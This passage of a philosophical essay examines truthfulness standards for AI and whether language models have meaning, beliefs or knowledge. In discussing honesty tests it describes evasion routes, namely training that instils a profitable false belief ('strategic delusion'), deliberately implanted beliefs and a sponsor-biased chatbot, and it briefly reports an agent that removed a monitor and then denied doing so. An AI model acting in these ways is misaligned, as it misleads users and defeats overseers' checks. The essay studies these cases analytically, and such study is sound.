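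Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and evaluators who have laboratory results rate the claim about the hat 0.1. If the benchmark systems, working from the same product sheet as the chatbot, rate it 0.2, the claim is negligent. If they rate it 0.7 because the sheet was misleading, the claim is false but not negligent. The standard rises as developers improve the benchmark systems.

Evaluators would very probably fail the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, because a competent system can work out that a guess at a stranger's birthday is nearly always wrong. They could do so without deciding whether DeepSeek-V3 was bluffing.

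The verdict does not depend on why the system made the statement. The claim about the hat is equally negligent if it came from training on sales, from a popular mistake or from a misread product sheet. In human law, it often matters whether a speaker intended to deceive, but Evans and colleagues think it unclear how to apply that test to AI, and asking about intent would bring back the difficulties about belief. They also don't need to establish intent to prevent lies, because a ban on all recognisable falsehoods covers the motivated ones. A careless mistake and a sales strategy therefore get the same verdict, though they allow that later standards might treat the two differently. Who should be held responsible for a negligent falsehood is a separate question.

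### Why not enforce honesty alone?

Evans and colleagues think certifying systems as honest could be a useful part of a larger scheme. They object to relying on it alone, partly because a developer who wanted to evade an honesty test could build a system that nobody can interpret, perhaps even one to which the concept of belief hardly applies. Training could also produce such a system without anyone intending it, if the system got more reward when the honesty check didn't work on it. Regulators could certify only the kinds of system they know how to check, but that might make certification so expensive and restrictive that few developers would take part.

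It may also be unclear who the speaker is. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied, although the spokesperson did not. A product made of many connected AI systems could produce a falsehood in the same way, without any part saying something it disbelieved. The product would still violate a truthfulness standard if, as a whole, it could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

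Their most interesting objection is that a system could develop what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards it both for honesty and for making a false statement, it can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell a food supplement that does nothing for colds. Saying that the supplement prevents colds brings 30 sales in 100 conversations, and telling the truth brings 10. The chatbot gets a point for each sale, but loses 50 points if a check of those conversations finds that it said something it did not believe. It therefore scores −20 if it lies and 10 if it tells the truth. If it has come to believe that the supplement prevents colds, it scores 30, because it makes the sales and passes the check, so the training favours the false belief. A test like MASK would not detect the problem, since the chatbot would give the same false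 answer under neutral questioning.

A developer could also deliberately induce a delusion that misleads customers but does not interfere with the system's other work. *Believe It or Not* (2025) provides evidence that something like this is feasible. The researchers trained models on invented documents that supported false claims, and in some versions they began each document with a notice that it was false. The notices weakened what the paper calls implanted beliefs when the claims were egregious, but not when they were more plausible. This supports the worry about deliberately induced delusions, but it does not show that a system would become deluded merely because delusion was advantageous, as in the supplement example.

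The argument from strategic delusion doesn't require AI systems to have beliefs, although the term, taken literally, implies that they do. Even if models believe nothing, training may change the neutral answer to match the profitable one, and an honesty test that relies on the neutral answer will then miss the falsehood.

### Does "could have recognised" bring knowledge back in?

Recognising that something is false means coming to know that it is false. A court deciding whether a person was negligent may also ask what a reasonable person would have known. The standard might therefore seem to assume that AI systems can know things.

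Judging a system's statement this way does not require deciding whether that system knows or believes anything. Whether the system had some information depends on which documents were in its prompt or within reach of its search tool, and evaluators can check this in a record of the session. Whether AI of the time could have recognised the falsehood depends on how other systems score the statement. A sceptic who thinks that no model knows anything could carry out the whole procedure. The benchmark systems do have to be reliable, and some philosophers might call their reliability a kind of knowledge, but the verdict would be the same either way.

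Evaluators can't as easily ignore what a system knows when it talks about itself, because whether "I don't know" is true depends on what the system knows. If the sceptics are right that these systems know nothing, "I don't know" is always true, and a chatbot could use it to avoid any question without stating a falsehood. Evans and colleagues accept that, without reliable tools for looking inside the system, evaluators could judge such statements only by indirect evidence, which would often be insufficient.

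This is a problem for them because they hope that users will catch misleading systems by asking follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask, "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" The answer is useful only if someone can hold the system accountable for it. They suggest asking instead whether a named firm of auditors would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. Because that question is about the auditors, evaluators can check the answer against the firm's published judgements. Some of a system's statements about itself are also easy to check. A log showing that ChatGPT never opened Guinzburg's essays would refute its claim to be reading every word.

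### Truth and credibility

Evaluators can compare a statement only with what they have good reason to think is true. They therefore measure credibility, meaning how well a statement holds up when a competent panel judges it by the evidence available at the time. The difference between credibility and truth doesn't matter for a statement about the capital of France, but a panel of geologists in 1930 would probably have marked down a confident statement that the continents move.

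The difference matters more once developers train systems to pass, because the training rewards whatever the panel accepts, even when the panel is wrong. If most of the public is attached to a falsehood, the panel will be under pressure to accept it, and a system that has to be consistent may need to assert other falsehoods to support it.

Evans and colleagues anticipate much of this. They warn that political interests could capture the evaluators, and recommend that evaluators treat many of their judgements as provisional and keep reviewing them. They would also let a system say almost anything if it hedges enough, even that the Earth seems flat to it although nearly every scientist disagrees. A chatbot in 1930 could have defended continental drift this way. This is real protection, but users notice when a normally confident system starts to hedge, and may therefore doubt a claim that is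 true.

The problem becomes worse when a system understands a subject better than its evaluators do. If they penalise claims they cannot check, nobody benefits from the system's understanding, but if they accept those claims, the system can lie without penalty. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this was not yet a problem because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but that is no longer a safe assumption. They suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, though someone must first establish that the evaluating systems can be trusted.

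Honesty has an advantage as a standard when a system is right and the panel is wrong. The system can pass a perfect honesty test by saying what it believes, but under a truthfulness standard it must hedge or stay silent. Checking statements is still worthwhile, since competent evaluators can agree on the answers to most of the questions people ask chatbots. But the possibility that the panel is wrong is a reason to be careful about using the word "truthful" on a certificate, where "credible" would be a weaker and more accurate claim.

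### Error and deception

Suppose two chatbots each wrongly tell a patient that two medicines are safe to take together. One misread a table, while the other's developer trained it to promote a sponsor's medicine. If other systems of the time would have avoided the mistake, both statements are negligent falsehoods and get the same mark. But the second chatbot will probably mislead patients again whenever the sponsor's sales are at stake. If those situations are rare, it may even have the better average score. Evans and colleagues recommend searching for a system's worst falsehoods as well as measuring its average score. The search would help find such cases but would not explain why they happen.

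Researchers who want to separate error from deception need a substitute for belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting deception with probes, defines a "knowing falsehood" for this purpose. It concedes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and adopts working criteria. By one of them, a model believes a statement if the model denies it under some pressure or incentive, but very probably asserts it once researchers make the smallest change that removes the incentive. If deleting the sponsor's name from the prompt makes the second chatbot warn the patient, its earlier answer was a knowing falsehood. The first chatbot would still misread the table after the name was deleted.

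This criterion resembles the test in Evans and colleagues' footnote, because both vary the circumstances and check what the system says. But the two can disagree about a deluded system. The supplement chatbot would still say that the supplement prevents colds after researchers removed the incentive to sell it, so by this criterion its claim is not a knowing falsehood. The claim could still be a lie by the footnote's test, which also imagines changes made before the conversation. If some other falsehood had been more profitable, training would have instilled that one instead. The footnote's test therefore covers the case that worried Evans and colleagues, but it also counts as a lie something that the chatbot, if it has beliefs, says sincerely.

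Researchers can study some kinds of deception without any test for belief. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) records whether a model *recommends* deception, which avoids having to establish the model's intent. Models generally recommended it less when they reasoned before answering, and the effect grew with the length of the reasoning. This is useful to know about a chatbot that gives advice, but a model might recommend honesty to others and still deceive its own users.

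A score for false statements also leaves out misleading truths. Stone and Stojnić argue that ChatGPT's extravagant flattery would have been manipulative even if the chatbot had read Guinzburg's essays and the praise had been deserved, because such flattery encourages people to overestimate the chatbot and use it compulsively. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to avoid misleading truths, but leave these out of the basic standard because they are hard to define precisely. A system with an incentive to mislead could then switch from falsehoods to selected truths, just when people have come to trust it because it is certified.

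### Do the outputs mean anything?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's outputs can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny it. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

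If both are right, the outputs have no meaning, and a meaningless string cannot be a falsehood, negligent or otherwise.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would understand her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention fixes what "bat" means here. They extend the point to every word, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

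Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that the model never gets the information it would need. Tokens often do not match meaningful words, and the model receives each one only as a number. The letters of "bat" get the same code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same sort of network can learn to process protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in the network that marks its data as language. In their view, if a model has any intentions, it intends to predict tokens.

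Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer a reply based on the work of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Suppose the only sentence Luke has read about the mathematician Peano says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke repeats this in a text message. The message is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's message refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model also gets its words from text with that sort of history.

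This argument is not decisive, and its proponents do not claim that it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke himself required a person who picks up a name to *intend* to use it as others do. Otherwise, someone who called a pet aardvark Napoleon would be referring to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam had a similar requirement. Whether models can meet it remains controversial.

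Stone and Stojnić give a better reply by rejecting the first premise even for people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. The word "rats" keeps its ordinary meaning even when it is said by mistake. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed the message. What a speaker means can differ from what the words mean, and the words get their meaning from conventions and from their history.

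On this account, the word that matters is the one the speaker's language system selected, whether or not she intended it. That explains both the slip of the tongue and the case of Sita, who selected the word for the animal. The account can also apply to models. The network starts with the same code for both senses of "bat", but then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that the adjusted representations distinguish a word's senses. This undermines one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main reasons for thinking that a model cannot tell the two kinds of bat apart.

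Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that uses exactly our sentences but with very different meanings. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning, because a model trained on that community's text would presumably have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. But Putnam's Twin Earth is a similar case involving people. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there knew chemistry, people used the word "water" just as we did, yet referred to a different substance. If words can differ in meaning without any relevant difference inside the speaker, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example does not show that a model's words are meaningless.

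The first premise therefore looks doubtful. But evaluators could still use the truthfulness standard even if the whole argument succeeded. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can learn from chatbots by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the meaning readers find this way "ersatz". Evans and colleagues already interpret ambiguous statements according to how a listener would probably take them. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If nine listeners in ten would think of height, the statement gets an accuracy score of about 0.9. Evaluators could apply the same method to ersatz meanings and reach the same verdicts. They would only have to say that the chatbot produced text a reader would take to state a falsehood, rather than that the chatbot *stated* one.

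## The view that language models believe and know nothing

Someone who thinks that language models believe nothing can still use Evans and colleagues' standard, because it applies only to statements. But if models have no beliefs, tests like MASK do not measure honesty. The best-known argument that models have no beliefs is Shanahan's, which applies to bare models and to simple chatbots built on them.

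### Bob, BOT and Burundi

Shanahan imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, the same question. BOT also answers Burundi. Alice might say that they both knew the answer, and Shanahan asks whether "knew" would mean the same thing in both cases.

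Bob understands that a person is asking him a question, has some idea of what she already knows, and answers to tell her something. If she doubted him, he could look at a map, ask somebody else or argue the point. BOT does none of this. It adds Alice's question to some hidden text and passes the result to the bare model. In Shanahan's terms, we are really asking the bare model how a text like this would probably continue, given the statistics of human writing, and "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a good answer to that question.

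Shanahan is prepared to say that a language model knows which words tend to follow which, but he thinks it a serious confusion to treat this as knowledge of geography. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that it could know. We can say that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but someone who said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was would be speaking figuratively.

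Shanahan does not rely on any particular theory of belief. He explains in a footnote that asking whether a system "really" believes something means asking whether we would still want to use the word "believes" once we knew more about it. The answer can therefore change as systems change, and he does not claim that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs.

### From "it predicts words" to "it believes nothing"

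The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, but a system might do both. An actor who has memorised a line about Burundi, for example, can predict the next word of the script and may also know the geography.

In their book *Going Whole Hog*, which argues that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of inference the "just an X" fallacy. Sceptics go from "it predicts text" to "it *just* predicts text", a step that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, Michael Jordan would be just a basketball player because he is one, and a hundred-dollar bill would have no value because it is made of dyed linen and cotton.

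Cappelen and Dever grant that a more careful sceptic avoids this fallacy by adding the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They object that nobody has shown this, or knows how to show anything similar for the human brain. They also pose a dilemma about what the sceptic is trying to explain. If the chatbot's understanding of questions is included, the sceptic has admitted that it understands them, and if it is left out, the sceptic has assumed the point in dispute. But a sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing the evidence in words that both sides accept, and then arguing that text prediction explains it best. For example, both sides can accept that the chatbot usually outputs a true sentence when someone asks about Burundi.

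In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments of this more careful kind. Two of the four authors work at Google, which develops chatbots. The paper argues that an explanation in terms of prediction makes beliefs superfluous only if it is both incompatible with the explanation in terms of belief and better than it.

They doubt that the explanations compete. We can explain why Bob reached for an atlas by describing his neurons or by saying that he wanted to check his answer, and most people accept both. The training goal does not rule out beliefs or reasoning either. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, so a model might have learned to reason because reasoning helped it predict.

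They also doubt that prediction explains a model's outputs better. "It multiplied matrices" and "it predicted the next token" are true of every output, so we can't use either to predict what the model will get right. The hypothesis that a model can track what people believe is more informative, because it implies that the model will pass many different tests of that ability.

This objection works against the slogans but not against more specific explanations. Kalai and colleagues worked out from the training goal roughly how often a base model should get birthdays wrong. Lin and colleagues reasoned that if models imitate human writing, larger ones should repeat more popular errors, and the larger ones did. Such explanations do make predictions, but they are compatible with an explanation in terms of belief. If a person raised among superstitious people repeats their superstitions, we can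 explain this by her upbringing without denying that she believes them.

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that debunking sometimes succeeds. For example, the training text contains many descriptions of people's feelings, which may completely explain why a model produces similar ones. If so, the output is no evidence that the model feels anything. They also admit that everyone who credits chatbots with minds may be mistaken. They conclude only that models may have beliefs in some undemanding sense, and they accept that the undemanding accounts may be false or incomplete as accounts of human belief.

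Cappelen and Dever want to establish much more, starting from what users observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. A system that reliably gives right answers about a subject must know something about it, and knowing something requires believing it. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs. They treat these steps as reasonable inferences that strong evidence could overturn, and admit that their full conclusion is controversial, "to put it mildly".

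A pocket calculator also reliably gives correct answers to questions about arithmetic, and few people think it believes that seven eights are fifty-six. Cappelen and Dever could say that a calculator doesn't answer questions in the relevant sense, because it doesn't understand them. But their argument would then depend on their opening observation that ChatGPT *does* understand, which a sceptic denies. They support that observation by pointing to hundreds of millions of users who think ChatGPT understands them. Grzankowski and colleagues give such impressions less weight. They count them as evidence that further facts can defeat, as when a very simple program fools somebody for a while.

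### A world to check against

Shanahan has another argument, which does not depend on the word "just". Shanahan denies that a bare model's internal mechanisms deserve to be called beliefs, however well it has learned to predict text, because it has nothing outside its text to check its output against. To have any beliefs at all about the world we share, a system must be able to "update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". Bob meets this condition even if he never checks where Burundi is, because he is able to check things and change his mind.

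Grzankowski and colleagues discuss arguments of this form, which conclude from how a model works or came about that it lacks some mental state. They reply that such arguments always depend on a claim about what the mental state requires, and that cognitive science is too young to settle most of these claims. They are right that whoever makes such an argument must defend that claim, but Shanahan's condition is more plausible than most. If no evidence could ever change what a system outputs about Burundi, it would be odd to call the state that produces the output a belief.

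Shanahan also accepts that developers can extend a system so that it comes closer to meeting the condition. One example is a chatbot that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its own model to stay accurate. Shanahan finds it more natural to speak of beliefs here, as long as we mean the beliefs of the whole system, because the model inside it still only predicts text.

Another example is a model that takes in images as well as text. At the time, most such models had learned fixed correlations between pictures and words. Such a model might output "This is a picture of a dog" because of a kennel in the background, even if there was no dog. Shanahan thinks that talk of belief would be less problematic if a system made guesses about an image, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and then retrained its language model to avoid the false ones.

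Shanahan also discusses SayCan, a robot that does household jobs. If someone asks it to clean up a spill, a language model proposes steps, such as finding a sponge, and scores them for usefulness. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each step is at that moment, and the robot takes the step with the best combined score. The robot acts in the same world as we do, but its model learned language from text alone, before anyone connected it to a robot, and the robot uses language for far less than a person does. Shanahan therefore advises as much caution about its "beliefs" as about a chatbot's.

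In all these cases, Shanahan reminds the reader that people share a way of life and an evolutionary history with each other but not with any AI system. The reminder makes more sense as advice to be careful, because behaviour that would show belief in a person may have a different cause in a machine. If belief strictly required this shared background, no machine could ever have beliefs, and Shanahan does not claim that.

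### How far the agents of 2026 meet the condition

AI agents now do much of what Shanahan could only imagine in 2022. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased Claude model to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a function connected with the prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents, which wrote hundreds of small programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known values.

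During this attempt, the model found a new lower bound. Anthropic reports that the model then had some agents review the proofs and search for counterexamples, and others prove the result again from scratch. The agents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published it.

This is checking and revising in a straightforward sense. An idea can fail a numerical check however likely its words were, and when ideas failed, the system tried others. The objection that mathematics is not the world Alice and Bob share applies more to this example than to agents in general, which also search the web, change files and write to people.

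An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but this does not seem to rule out belief. What the agent finds out goes into the text of the session or into saved files, and a new session without these begins from the same point as the last one. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia may accept a correction, act on it for ten minutes and then forget it, and we would hardly say that he believes nothing. Shanahan's condition also applies to the whole system, which includes the files.

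The word "appropriately" causes more difficulty. Cappelen and Dever give the example of ChatGPT attributing the book *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. If the user replies that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. The user is right, but a chatbot that accepted every correction would do the same. To find out whether ChatGPT is responding to evidence, one would also have to give it a false correction, such as that Donald Davidson wrote the book, and see whether ChatGPT accepted it.

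Agents sometimes respond badly to evidence. The OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitor told the user it had not, although its own earlier actions showed that it had. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

It is unclear how much such failures count against belief. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model that fails on slight variations of a task to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would begin to suspect that the student had memorised the answers, and we should likewise be less confident that the model has the ability the task was supposed to show. They accept this reasoning in principle, but warn that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. For example, chatbots had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but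 the network may receive the word as pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which would make this more a problem with the input than with the reasoning.

Other mistakes resemble those people make in haste. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story stated that the mother had died. Similarly, when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Cappelen and Dever add that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

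These replies are good against a sceptic who relies on a few odd mistakes. They would be weaker as a defence of a system that regularly ignored evidence, since Shanahan's condition for belief is responding to evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence that a mental state is absent. But the agents of 2026 do not show such a pattern, at least in work where a program or a proof can clearly establish whether they are right. There they come close enough to meeting Shanahan's condition that it no longer supports flatly denying that they have beliefs. It still supports that denial for a bare model and for a chatbot like BOT.

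### Maps, abacuses and traffic lights

Some critics would deny that language models know anything even if the models were better agents. In *LLMs don't know anything*, a short reply to Yildirim and Paul's proposal that models have instrumental knowledge, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue that a language model is a tool. We do not think that a map knows how to get home, since it has no home to get to, or that an abacus is good at sums, since it has no debts to work out. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. The makers of a language model presumably include everyone who wrote its training text, because the engineers may know nothing about subjects the model can answer questions about, such as Burundi.

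In a separate argument, Goddu and colleagues hold that people get their idea of a cause from experience of their own and others' actions, and that no amount of prediction from observations can provide it. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red, can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would change them. Someone who thought a lamp in the room was producing them would make the same prediction. The mistake would show only if somebody intervened, for example by drawing the curtains.

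For this reason, they also object to Yildirim and Paul's use of the word "instrumental". Psychologists normally use it for what an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions, for example, that pressing a lever brings food. A system that has only learned to guess what comes next has learned nothing of that kind.

The distinction between predicting and intervening is sound, but training text differs from the lights on the wall because it is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next. A model that predicts these descriptions well has to get the effects of actions right, at least for the sorts of action that people write about. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the model is still only predicting descriptions. That reply is less convincing for today's agents, which act and receive the results, much as the animal with the lever does. They run commands and get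 the output back, and developers train them partly by rewarding actions that succeed.

The argument then depends mainly on the claim that a model is not an agent. According to Goddu and colleagues, a model has no tasks of its own, only ours, and strictly speaking does nothing. They say it is absurd to think that a model of something could become the thing it models. This is true of storms, since a computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of a chess player can win at chess. We would need a further argument to show that knowing is more like producing rain than like winning at chess.

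Shanahan would probably not accept the argument from what a tool is for, because Shanahan thinks the nature of the finished product matters more than how it came about. Shanahan imagines training a network from scratch using only the approval of an astronomical number of human raters. At first the network would produce random tokens, and the raters would favour the rare outputs that contained a meaningful phrase. After an extremely long time, it would do what an ordinary language model does. Shanahan thinks we should then describe the two in the same way, despite their very different training.

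### Results that no maker or user had

Goddu and colleagues say that the knowledge belongs to the tool's maker and user, not to the tool. This is easy to accept for a map, because a surveyor already knew where the roads were. But in October 2026, Claude models produced two results that none of their makers or users knew beforehand.

One result solved a puzzle about the origin of a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign data securely. The US standards agency NIST adopted the curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers, called seeds, from which the curves came, but had not explained where it got them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation people had, which was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The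 colleague said to have written the code could not remember the details.

According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. In under 30 minutes, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

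This answer is easy to check. One starts the generator with a time from 1997 or 1998, takes its output 20 bytes at a time, and discards any seed that does not give a valid curve. If a published seed appears, the time was right. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds and only about 63 million seconds in two years, so an accidental match is practically impossible. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to confirm the answer. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found a good explanation for that.

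Somebody at the NSA presumably once knew how the seeds came about, but nobody who built or used Claude did. The best-known written account was wrong, and a system that merely repeated it would have answered with the joke sentence.

Nobody had known the other result before. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which for 100 variables is more than a million trillion trillion. The exponential time hypothesis was that such problems take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm also counts the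 solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output and with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

A new result does not by itself show that a tool knows something. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it uses a method built in by a designer who understood multiplication. By contrast, nobody gave Claude a method for solving 3-SAT this fast, because no such method was known.

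The best answer open to Goddu and colleagues is that nobody knew these things until people checked them. If a telescope photographs a new comet while the astronomers are asleep, the photograph contains the information, but nobody knows about the comet until someone looks at the photograph. Similarly, Claude's answer about the seeds may have been only a string of symbols until people confirmed it. The 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis make this more plausible, because such a system's output is of little use until someone has sorted the good ideas from the bad. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its new bound, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it.

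Valsorda's account also fits this answer. It credits ten named people at Anthropic with solving the riddle, and they received Valsorda's bounty and gave it to charity. But a bounty has to go to someone who can accept it, so the credit is weak evidence of who knew the solution first.

The 3-SAT algorithm is harder to fit into this answer because machines did much of the checking. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the result. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as stating that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed proof. People can know that the hypothesis is false by relying on these checks, just as astronomers rely on telescopes. But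 then they know it because machines checked the proof, and it is no longer clear that a person had to check the proof before the result could count as knowledge.

The answer also needs a reason why checking should count only when people do it. A mathematician who proves a theorem alone and checks the proof carefully knows the theorem is true before she shows it to anyone. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's agents had refereed the proofs and searched for counterexamples before Anthropic's mathematicians examined the result. The telescope did no such checking of its photograph. If Goddu and colleagues reply that Claude's checking does not count because Claude is a tool, they are assuming what the example was meant to test.

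So we can learn things from a model that none of its makers or users already knew. On the usual account, knowing the results would also require believing them, so this does not show that Claude knew them. Goddu and colleagues can still hold that only an agent with purposes of its own can know anything. But the examples of the map and the abacus give them little support, because neither has tried an idea, found that it failed and tried another, as Claude did.

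## The view that models have beliefs if belief predicts what they do

On the usual account, knowing something requires believing it, so if Claude knew that its 3-SAT algorithm worked, it also believed that it did. Interpretationists think that we find out what a system believes by working out which beliefs would make sense of its actions. On this view, an observer could discover that a language model has beliefs without knowing how it works internally.

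### The intentional stance

Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system is rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour.

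Dennett argues that the method would still be needed even if physics could predict everything people do. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A man telephones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, by calculating every turn the car will take, but has no idea how the Earthling did it so easily. If the car's road had been closed, it would have arrived by another. Dennett concludes that human affairs contain patterns that survive any number of small physical variations.

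Anyone with a model's weights and enough time is in the Martian's position. They could calculate the probability of every next token, but they would not learn from the calculation why the model's answers to differently worded questions about the same patient are consistent.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to chatbots in a 2025 manuscript, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* On their definition, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it is rational and has them. The definition treats beliefs and desires together because neither predicts much without the other. For example, someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Goldstein and Lederman suggest that a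 chatbot generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has whatever goals its prompt sets. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a cake recipe, we can predict that such a chatbot will leave out the almonds.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a different reason for taking the view seriously. They consider the idea that a language model passes on what people wrote, as a photocopier does. They think this idea can explain even sentences nobody has written before, but has trouble explaining a model making up a new name and using it for a new thing, since no earlier writer gave the name that meaning. Such cases are easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions.

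### What a thermostat believes

It is unclear what counts as "sufficiently well", and the standard example of the problem is a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes one from the intentional stance, saying that it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees, noticed at noon that the room was colder, and closed its switch because it thought this would help. This description predicts the thermostat's behaviour about as well as anything could. If accurate prediction is enough for belief, then thermostats have beliefs, and it is not very interesting to learn that chatbots do too.

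One could accept this and say that a thermostat has one or two very simple beliefs. Dennett requires the predictions to be voluminous, which already makes a thermostat a poor example of a believer. But the *Comments* propose a better test, the "unity condition", under which talk of belief must group together behaviour that no mechanical description groups together. A hungry animal digs, climbs, waits by a hole or follows a smell, depending on what it has seen or heard. Its muscles do different things each time, and there is no reason to expect one chemical explanation that covers all these episodes and nothing else. The episodes are alike in that the animal wanted food and did what it thought would get it some.

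The thermostat does not meet this condition. If it works by a metal strip that bends as it cools, the bending explains every time the switch closes. It also explains why the switch closes when someone holds an ice cube against the thermostat, a case where we could say the thermostat falsely believes the room is cold. Attributing that belief to the thermostat adds no predictions and groups no events that the bending strip doesn't already group.

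The obvious alternative to saying that a language model has beliefs is to say that it predicts the next token. That description applies to everything the model outputs, so it does not show what a recommendation to test a patient's kidneys has in common with a refusal to bet that the patient is healthy. A belief about the patient might connect them. Testing this requires collecting many different kinds of answers and checking whether the same belief predicts them all.

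### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder did this for yes/no questions whose answers the model cannot be sure of. They asked whether one hidden number between 0 and 1, *z*, could account for all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes.

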